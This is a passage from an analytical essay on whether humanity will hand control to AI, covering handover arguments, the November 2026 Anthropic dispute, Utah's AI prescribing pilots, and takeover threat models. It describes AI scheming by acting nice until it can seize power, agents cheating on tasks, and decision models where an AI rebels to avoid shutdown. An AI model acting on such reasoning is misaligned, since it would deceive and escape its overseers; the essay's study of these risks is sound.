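The third premise is the most plausible in the long run, and Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons for it. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but developers can build AI with moral aims from the start, so it could be more compassionate or scrupulous than people can. A superintelligence would be better at hard practical problems, such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in a scramble. It would also be faster, and some threats may require a quicker response than any person can give. Bentham's Bulldog says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but if it were, they would already prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

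Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog mean different things by "better". Alexander means better for humans. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to look for the correct moral theory, if there is one, and to act on it even where it differs greatly from what people now believe. If there is no correct theory, Bentham's Bulldog wants the systems to act on a compromise among the views people would reach after careful reflection.

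Their example from population ethics shows how much could depend on the answer. Totalism, one theory they discuss, judges a population by adding up everyone's welfare. On critical-level theories, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one world has a billion people at a welfare of 100 each, and another has a trillion people at a welfare of 1. The totals are 100 billion and 1 trillion, so a totalist prefers the larger world. With a threshold of 5, each person in the smaller world adds 95 and each person in the larger world subtracts 4. The totals are then 95 billion and minus 4 trillion, so the smaller world is better. An AI that chose the wrong theory would create a disaster while believing it had done extremely well.

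Bentham's Bulldog takes this as a reason to hand control to AI, since philosophers haven't settled such questions and most people never think about them. People in control probably wouldn't create the crowded world even if they learned that they ought to. Others may find that reassuring, because anyone who wants government to serve the people who exist now would think an AI that filled the galaxy with barely happy strangers was ignoring the people it should serve.

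A more modest argument is based on past mistakes. Nearly every earlier society did things that we now find appalling, so ours probably does too, and people might one day mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds. This is a good reason to take moral advice from AI, but it supports handing over control only if people would ignore the advice. Bentham's Bulldog expects that they would, because most people have hardly considered the suffering of wild animals and would probably still not care if a superintelligence told them it mattered. However, many of the errors we now regret, including slavery, ended partly because people changed their minds.

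### How anyone could know

Teslo asks how people could establish that an AI was benevolent. The premise that they could is the hardest to defend, because a system that wanted power and a system that wanted to help would both have reason to behave well before getting power.

Bentham's Bulldog lists what people should look for before handing control to AI systems. People should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, either from friendly behaviour in important situations where the systems could have misbehaved, or from interpretability work, which examines a model's internal workings to find out its goals. The systems should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and consistent in what they want. They should have done well at lower-stakes jobs such as running a company, and there should be a period in which people make the biggest decisions mostly in consultation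 with them.

These conditions are sensible, but two of them are in tension. One is that AI systems should sometimes hold moral views that people don't, as a sign of philosophical ability. An observer would have trouble telling whether such an AI had discovered something or was misaligned. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI is better than the best humans at philosophy, and then asking the AI whether its conclusions are objectively true. The philosophers could judge the arguments they could follow, but they would be least able to help with conclusions that no human would have reached, which are the main reason for preferring this kind of AI.

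The test jobs have a similar weakness. An AI that runs a company well does so while courts, police and shareholders can still stop it. People can't observe in advance how it would behave if no one could stop it.

### How sure people would have to be

No government is certain to turn out well, so people who favor handing control to an AI don't have to prove that it is certain to be safe. How sure people should be depends on whether they could undo a mistake. Suppose, with invented scores, that human government is worth 60, good AI government 90, and permanent rule by a bad AI 0. If the chance that the AI is bad is *p*, handing over control is worth 90 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 60 only if *p* is below one third. If people could instead remove a bad AI and end up at 50 after the damage, the average would be 90 − 40*p*, and handing over control would be better for any *p* below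 three quarters. If people also value ruling themselves at 15 points, human government is worth 75, so a permanent handover is better only if *p* is below one sixth.

Bentham's Bulldog would use very different scores. They guess that a future without handover has less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories, which has less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct theory. If the best future is worth 100, human control is then worth less than 1, and handing over would be the better bet even with a 98 percent chance of getting nothing. But if a bad AI ruler would be as bad as a good one would be good, handing over is the better bet only if the chance of a bad one is below about half. The answer depends almost entirely on the guesses, and on counting vast numbers of digital minds in distant galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about people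 on Earth has no reason to accept odds anywhere near these.

All these calculations compare handing over control with never doing so, but people could also wait. In the first example, reducing *p* from one quarter to one twentieth raises the average from 67.5 to 85.5, which would justify a long delay unless the delay were dangerous. Bentham's Bulldog leaves the timing open, remarking that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, but worries that steps to prevent a handover in the short term would make it less likely ever to happen.

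### Who would have to agree

Teslo thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. Her main criticism is that even under a perfectly benevolent AI, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also has not found a satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another.

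Bentham's Bulldog thinks a handover could be entirely lawful. A country might give digital minds political rights because their interests matter, in keeping with the liberal tradition, and these minds would eventually be so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. In a country with 100 million human voters, a million AI voters whose number doubled every year would be in the majority after seven years, and the humans could no longer reverse the decision to grant those rights by voting.

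Bentham's Bulldog replies that the only way to prevent this, in a world full of digital minds, is to deny them a vote, which would be a far larger disenfranchisement. But a society could also limit how many digital minds it creates, or protect their welfare by law without giving each copy a vote, as it protects children who can't vote. Bentham's Bulldog makes a stronger argument in comparing a handover to leaving the world to the next generation. Parents can't reverse that either, and most would refuse to lock in their own values even if they could. Still, parents bring up their successors, share a nature with them, and hand over control across several decades.

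Bentham's Bulldog expects this kind of handover to include a few distinct decisions, even though it might be gradual, because AI systems would eventually need control of the legal system and somebody would have to grant it. If so, people would have at least one clear chance to refuse.

### Those who want it and those who expect it

Many people who talk about handing control to AI don't want it to happen. Teslo opens with an employee of a big AI lab who says that permanent rule by an AI is "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence arrives. He thinks nobody can now stop it from arriving, and his greatest fear is that everyone might die. Others in her account hope for a benevolent AI ruler.

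Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs hold the view in some form, and that the share is higher among those in core roles inside the labs. This is an informal estimate made after a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, not a survey result. It combines people who welcome a handover with people who are resigned to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same figure for people who *support* handover, which is a stronger claim.

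Someone who welcomes a handover has to defend the four premises, while someone who merely expects one can reject them all and point to competition instead. Redwood Research takes roughly the second position, arguing that not deferring to AI becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves, and that keeping sufficiently capable systems under control eventually becomes infeasible. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that an organisation ends up giving more and more of itself to bringing AI about, whatever its original goal. Some people hold both positions. Bentham's Bulldog wants a handover and also thinks that humans will probably lose control of most important decisions in the long run anyway, so the choice is which AI systems get to make them.

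The resigned position is the weaker guide to what people should do, because it holds only if nobody can stop. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop on their own. They sound like the managers in the two-firm game, who would welcome a fine if their rival had to pay it too.

### The dispute of November 2026

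Until November 2026, the debate over this view was mostly among insiders. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism". Nine days later, and a week after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, the article reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also mentioned an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

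Mills summarized Amodei's public statements. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans, and described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

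Amodei answered the same day. In a post quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He added that his essays constantly stress the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he opposes handing over governance but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He said it is often clearly desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also rejected the idea that government should go to whoever performs it best, saying that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

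His distinction works well for cars but less well for the economy he suggested was possible, in which AI decides whom to reward, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Tasks also add up. Each loan that our bank's software approved was a task, but when every bank lets software approve its loans, the software determines where a country's credit goes.

Williams doesn't believe the denial, and argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But a colleague's expectation is weak evidence of what Amodei wants. Mowshowitz, a critic of handover, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also called the original framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses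 an AI agent lets it make some decisions. The public record therefore supports Amodei about his own stated view, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic's staff believe. The company's answer was that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which describes the model and not the staff's views. Lovely makes a different objection, that trying to replace people with machines is already incompatible with democracy because nobody voted for it.

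Executives at rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he wants people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote about how widespread the belief in handover is in his essay *The Silent Consensus*, and told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". Ball added that people disagree about whether it's good, so the consensus, if there is one, is about what will happen. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected Ball's claim. Amodei accused such rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. None of the executives quoted explained how people would stay in charge of a superintelligence.

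### Whether there is another plan

Mowshowitz thinks nobody has explained this because nobody knows. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handover either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. He says most AI companies have no better solution, though they know people don't want a handover, and they talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work something out.

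This claim rests on a search that found no workable plan, so finding one would refute it. Avoiding superintelligence also requires rival companies and governments to all refrain from building it for as long as the danger lasts.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a way for people to build very capable AI and keep control of it. As Mowshowitz describes the proposal, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. They would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't expect this to happen by itself, and thinks that on the current path people would quickly lose control.

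The speed of AI progress matters a great deal to Barak's plan. Suppose people and their monitoring systems have ten times the ability they need today to catch a misaligned AI. If that ability doubles every year while AI's ability to evade them doubles every six months, the margin halves each year and is gone in a little over three years. If evasion also doubled once a year, the margin would stay at ten. The plan therefore needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

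## The view that people and institutions will keep control

Barak's plan needs somebody to deliberately limit the speed of AI progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think society already slows AI's effects without such a plan. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply small effects. They expect AI's effects to take decades, and people and organisations to keep most of the control.

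### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "intelligence" conflates capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have barely changed in tens of thousands of years, but people can now cross an ocean in hours because they have better tools. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to the power of whoever uses it. It gains power of its own only if it gets access to something important, such as a bank account or a prescription pad. For example, a program that knows more law than any judge can't send anyone to prison unless a state gives it the authority to sentence people.

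That is a good answer to the claim that enough intelligence turns into power by itself. It is weaker against the gradual view, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give AI systems access. In our bank example, management gave the software control over loans.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controlling AI will become a large part of people's work. When machines took over manual labour, many workers moved to operating and watching the machines, and something similar could happen as AI takes over mental labour. People would specify tasks, audit past decisions, monitor systems as they run and build fail-safes that stop them. They could do much of this without outthinking the system, just as a shopkeeper can order an audit without knowing much accounting. Firms would also have a commercial reason to keep control, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. If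 that is right, the firm that drops sign-off in the two-firm game earns less than its rival, so competition no longer pushes firms to drop it.

But AI might do the supervising too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) has not heard a reason why AI couldn't do whatever a human can, "including manage other AIs". Once an AI supervisor catches more mistakes than a person and costs less, a firm no longer has a business reason to employ the person. The most obvious remaining reason would be a law requiring somebody who can answer for the decision.

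### Why technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argue that each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The gains came after owners rearranged the whole factory around production lines. Similarly, a model that passes a medical exam is far from ready for hospital use, since exams test the parts of a doctor's job that are easiest to measure. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas where mistakes can kill.

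In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis that a long causal chain connects better AI to its effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at each link.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but rightly denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption is also compatible with a gradual loss of control, since our bank took more than a decade to lose control of its lending. A slow pace gives people valuable time to act, but doesn't ensure that they will.

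### What changed in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and set out a revised position. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in the way. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules.

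Narayanan and Kapoor still claim that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace, but their attitude to self-improving AI has changed more. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and saw no need to picture the world after one. The new organisation's first research question is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In its early tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work like this and on tasks where success is easy to verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of the verifiable kind. AI research involves plenty of both, so the gap might slow self-improvement without preventing it.

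The 2025 essay opposed drastic interventions based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, whereas the 2026 post also calls for "dramatic institutional change". The two positions are compatible, but the second makes it harder to argue that people will keep control by default, because institutions don't reform automatically. Reform could even remove a check on AI. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether drug testing could be faster, since slow clinical trials delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, but those trials are also one of the points at which people can reject such drugs.

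Their main answer to catastrophic risk in 2025 was already resilience, a society's capacity to withstand failures and recover from them. They now call it the most neglected defence and want to make it central. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would mean nobody can count on every model being aligned. Chin and colleagues similarly advise keeping failures recoverable.

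### Five brakes

A more concrete case for human control rests on existing arrangements. Several are in Utah, where a state office lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules.

Under *legal liability*, a court that finds AI has harmed someone looks for a person or company to pay. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law posted on 24 November. If a medical AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would let a patient sue anyone able to configure, constrain or disable it for malpractice, and recover the full amount from any one of them. People who can disable the AI would therefore have a good reason to do so before it causes harm.

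However, liability gives companies a reason to make AI safe, which doesn't always require keeping humans in control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor's review costs $4 per prescription and prevents half of all harmful errors, and that each error costs the company $50,000. If the AI makes one such error in 5,000 prescriptions, review saves an average of $5 per prescription, more than it costs. If the AI improves to one error in 50,000, review saves only 50 cents, and a company that cares only about money will drop it.

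Juries may also punish doctors for disagreeing with AI. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), which Nonalgorithmic summarises, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the story didn't mention AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent did, but this fell to 48.8 percent among those told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53 percent against one who had also read it beforehand. The first result gives doctors a reason to defer to AI, but the second gives them a reason to keep forming their own opinion first, which would preserve the skill our bank lost.

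Professional licensing stops AI from doing certain work unless a government makes an exception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating the profession must also sign any exemption the office grants, and that each exemption covers one company and one set of tasks. Licensing also means that a named person has a career to lose. But nobody needs a licence to write software, set prices or train a powerful AI model, so licensing doesn't cover much of what worries people about AI.

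*Property and contract law* keeps ownership with people, directly or through companies. An AI system can't ordinarily own a house or be a party to a contract, so what it earns belongs to somebody else. The contract for Utah's acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds the company Magic Health and its subsidiary and forbids them to disclaim liability for harm that their AI causes, so the state knows whom to pursue. Still, as Mowshowitz's examples showed, legal ownership doesn't guarantee control.

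Insurers have their own money at stake, and they can demand records, charge more for an AI system that nobody checks, or refuse to cover it. Companies in Utah's medical AI pilot programmes must either self-insure or buy cover that explicitly includes risks from AI before they treat anyone. A company rich enough to insure itself can avoid an insurer's demands, though, and insurers will favour AI over doctors once AI makes fewer costly mistakes. Insurers also couldn't sensibly price the loss of human control over civilisation, since there are no past cases and there might be nobody left to make a claim.

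Finally, *officials and workers guard their own authority*. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment (Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Doctors have income and status to protect as well as patients, which makes them a useful check on AI because they will keep watching after the public has lost interest. Such interests can also make people obstructive. Kapoor and colleagues complain of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

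### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the patient supplies photographs and medical details, and the system chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, after the fact. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

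The state says its pilots begin with two doctors approving each prescription, then move to weekly reviews, and later to monthly checks of at least 10 percent. To advance, a system must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case it should have refused. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's summit that nobody yet knows how accurate higher-risk medical AI needs to be.

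Doctronic's pilot is a strong illustration of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Doctors check the system, patients can ask for a human whenever they want, and a licensed physician's name is on every prescription. After a serious failure, the company must report to the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. The state can end the pilot at any time. Reviews also don't loosen automatically. The pilot started in October 2025, and in November 2026 Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request. The state had also made it harder to move to lighter review, which now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines instead of 250 in total.

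Yet each stage of Nolla's pilot gives the doctor less to do, and each reduction is reasonable given the one before. The gradual view expects people to lose control in this way. Utah's own draft law doesn't count checking a sample, or checking output after it has reached the patient, as "meaningful review". By that standard, meaningful review in the pilot ends with the hundredth patient. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary state agreement.

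The numbers are also small. Suppose that each patient gets one prescription, that one in a thousand is dangerous, and that doctors catch every dangerous one they see. There is a 90 percent chance that none turns up among the first 100 patients and a 61 percent chance that none has turned up by the 500th. Later, if doctors check a tenth of the prescriptions, nine out of ten dangerous ones escape the routine checks. The state would then depend on patients and pharmacists to report them. (Whether doctors really do catch the errors in front of them is a separate problem.)

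The whole programme has also grown in steps. Utah began with renewals because the task was narrow, and within a year it had authorised AI to diagnose acne and choose the treatment. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, calls the programme controversial and notes that the newest pilots could eventually provide care without human review. After Doctronic had run for about three months, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

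So far Utah has delegated a little decision-making to AI without ceding control. Plenty of doctors can treat acne without AI, and patients can usually stop using a wrong cream easily. The office says it is less willing to test AI where mistakes would be more harmful or harder to undo, but that it rules nothing out permanently. The gradual view would gain support if AI moved on to riskier medicines while fewer doctors learned to prescribe them unaided. Much stronger evidence that people will keep control would come from a state that saw bad results and put doctors back in charge with no more than inconvenience.

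### Barnett's prediction

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (1 November 2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett predicted that substantial AI regulation would probably come by default. He expected people to notice the danger and react, and objected that many stories about AI catastrophe assume humanity will be "asleep at the wheel". He therefore advised effective altruists to work on making regulation thoughtful and well targeted, and to worry less about whether it would happen at all. He warned that governments might act aggressively and still design their rules so badly that the risk of extinction hardly fell.

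Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is impatient with talk of rogue machine minds but says safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion in September 2026. A security incident and a researcher's public resignation set off the September episode. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since 2023.

The record on regulation is more mixed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to Tanner, American state legislatures introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which Biden had signed two days before Barnett's post. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026 a new federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose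 how their predictive tools were built and how they perform.

People have clearly paid attention to AI, but many of the rules they have made concern particular uses of it. A law on medical AI, for example, may protect patients well but do nothing about a company that trains a system capable of taking power. Barnett's warning about badly aimed regulation has therefore held up at least as well as his main prediction. People also had to campaign for the existing rules. If everyone who worried about AI had stopped campaigning because of Barnett's forecast, it would have been less likely to come true.

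### Speed, rivalry and AI that improves AI

The five brakes work best where AI use involves patients, customers and courts, and much less well inside an AI company. Its researchers need no licence to let AI design the next model, no patient can sue if the design goes wrong, and the company can adopt its own product without waiting for a cautious industry. The slow spread of technology is therefore least reassuring about AI companies, where very powerful systems would first appear.

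Lawmaking is slow. Utah started its first AI prescribing pilot in October 2025 and wrote its draft law for the 2027 legislative session. If AI's abilities doubled every six months, they would quadruple between one yearly session and the next. A list of permitted tasks could be obsolete within months, but a requirement that a doctor approve each prescription doesn't go out of date when the software improves, although the doctor may find it harder to spot a mistake.

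Competition between countries is a harder objection to answer, because every check on AI depends on a government willing to apply it. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, Sinha reports. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that if AI can rapidly improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over its adversaries. A government that believed this would have good reason to exempt its AI companies from rules that slowed them down. It would also have a reason to keep its own AI under firm control, since presidents and generals guard their authority at least as jealously as doctors do. But that would keep control with the government, which may not reassure everyone else.

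Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how fast society changes, not how fast AI improves, so AI's progress in 2026 doesn't by itself refute it. The pace of adoption is a better test. They expected AI's economic and social effects to take decades, but less than four years after ChatGPT's release, Utah authorised AI to prescribe acne creams without prior review. A doctor must first approve the prescriptions of the first hundred patients, and the state can cancel the contract that allows this.

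## The view that AI systems, or people using them, would take power without consent

Utah can cancel its prescribing contract because the company would comply and the software couldn't stop it. People who fear a seizure of power expect that some later AI system, or a small group commanding one, could refuse to comply. If they are right, people's willingness to hand over control matters much less. Besides the commercial pressure to delegate, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the way developers train AI as a reason to expect a takeover attempt. A system that learns to maximise its reward by any means may behave well only while doing so increases that reward.

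### Numbers, speed and coordination

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers who would win if AI systems around the world worked together against humanity, leaving aside why they might. He argues that even AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous, because there would be so much of it. Earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that could invent unbeatable weapons or talk anyone into anything.

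Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more efficiently, so there might soon be billions. The estimate is rough, but even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the first batch would still be several million, about the size of a very large army.

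Speed would also help AI systems. If copies of a system thought ten times as fast as people, they would have ten months' worth of thinking time for every month a parliament spent debating what to do about them.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems trying to take power would need somewhere to run where people couldn't unplug them, and could probably get it by recruiting human allies or hiding what they were doing. To show why lacking bodies might not make them harmless, he suggests imagining a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would feel unsafe even if they couldn't come to Earth.

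People might also never see a clear moment to resist. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems mostly behave well while they wait, so people create more of them and give them more to do. A few cause trouble, but not enough for the world to stop using AI. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who hate their government avoid hopeless attacks until enough others seem ready to join in, and then quickly start fighting. Even a group of systems with its own property might look ambiguous, because people would own that property on paper.

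All this depends on the AI systems coordinating, which Karnofsky assumes without trying to prove it. That assumption is less far-fetched now than it was in 2022. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents coordinating in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. But this doesn't show that AI agents would keep cooperating through a long conflict.

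### Why resistance might have to come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can resist only before superintelligence exists. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they write that once a rogue superintelligence is an opponent, humanity "has essentially already lost". They think it wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt that gave people a chance to shut it down.

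The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which Soares is president, argues that people could get in the way of almost any goal an AI had, by switching the system off or by building a second superintelligence with different goals. A misaligned system would therefore have a reason to remove them as a threat. Until it could do so, the institute says, the system's best plan would be to act nice, which doesn't take much intelligence.

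MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that real life would be harder for people than chess because an opponent has many more kinds of move. However, the comparison leaves out people's initial advantage. Chess players start with equal forces, but people start with nearly all the property, weapons and power stations, and a decent player with an extra queen can beat a much better one. A patient AI would presumably wait until people had given it control of enough of these resources.

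Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a smaller disaster to alert people to the danger in time. They think a disaster that people survived would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI, perhaps one that somebody had misused. Governments might then respond with rules against that misuse while companies went on building superintelligence.

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and lists three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. On the second question, the book's chapter on the fight is called "We'd Lose", but the accompanying *Resources for Chapter 6* makes the weaker claim that trying to counter or contain a superintelligence is "a dicey affair". That is still enough to support the book's advice about timing, because even if people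 had a one in five chance of beating a superintelligence, they would be much better off acting before they had to try. They may not have long to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks that on current trends AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, and also that it might not.

### When confrontation pays

Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of winning a confrontation. Call the value it places on victory *V*, on defeat *D*, and on continuing to cooperate *C*. It gains from confrontation when

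*p*V + (1 − *p*)D > C,

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (C − D)/(V − D). If V is 100, D is 0 and C is 30, the AI gains from fighting if its chance of winning is above 0.3. Raising C to 60 raises the required chance to 0.6. Making defeat worse also helps. With C back at 30 and D at −50, the required chance is about 0.53.

People can therefore make peace more likely by keeping the AI's chance of winning low or by making cooperation worth more to it. An AI with little to lose is the most dangerous. If it expects its developers to delete it next month whatever it does, C may be only 5, and a 6 percent chance of victory would be worth taking.

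*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares the value of obedience and takeover for an AI that people might shut down. The AI earns one unit of reward per period and values each period 99 percent as much as the one before. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in every period, obedience is worth about 50 units. A takeover that always succeeds is worth 99 units minus any reward lost in the fight, so the AI does better by rebelling unless it would lose more than about 49 units. An AI that valued each period only 90 percent as much as the last would never rebel in this model, even if it lost nothing in the fight.

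Saklakov assumes that a takeover can't fail. If it could fail, and failure was worth nothing, the AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success to prefer a takeover to obedience, ignoring the cost of the fight. If people cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent per period, obedience would be worth about 91 units and the AI would need a 92 percent chance. Promising not to use the off switch therefore seems to remove a cause of conflict, but owners who sincerely made that promise would have ceded control to keep the peace.

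Saklakov also proves that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no peaceful arrangement is stable. Rational people would foresee the attack and try to shut the system down first. The proof assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, which is a strong assumption because developers struggle to determine their systems' goals.

### Why both sides might reject a good deal

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI that has conflicting goals and about as much power as humanity. A vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain, so the model doesn't cover the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

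Suppose AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each side, so any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

Now suppose the two sides disagree about who would win. The AI puts its chances at 80 percent, so it won't accept a share below 0.64. People put theirs at 70 percent and won't accept less than 0.56. Those demands total 1.2, but there is only 1 to share. With these war costs, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

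Goldstein expects AI and people to disagree unusually often about who would win a conflict between them. They have no earlier wars to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win. Many people may also refuse to believe that software could be a party to a negotiation, and so put their own chances at 100 percent. Talking might not help, because both sides have private information and a motive to bluff. If an AI proved its strength by revealing a weakness in human defences, that would prompt people to fix it.

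Two sides that agree about everything can still go to war if neither can trust the other to keep its word later. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot worth 1 each year for two years. A war this year would destroy a fifth of the pot in both years, and the winner would keep the rest. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning a war this year but will have an 80 percent chance next year. If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting, so people can count on no more than 0.36. Their total from waiting is therefore at most 1.36, less than they can expect from attacking now.

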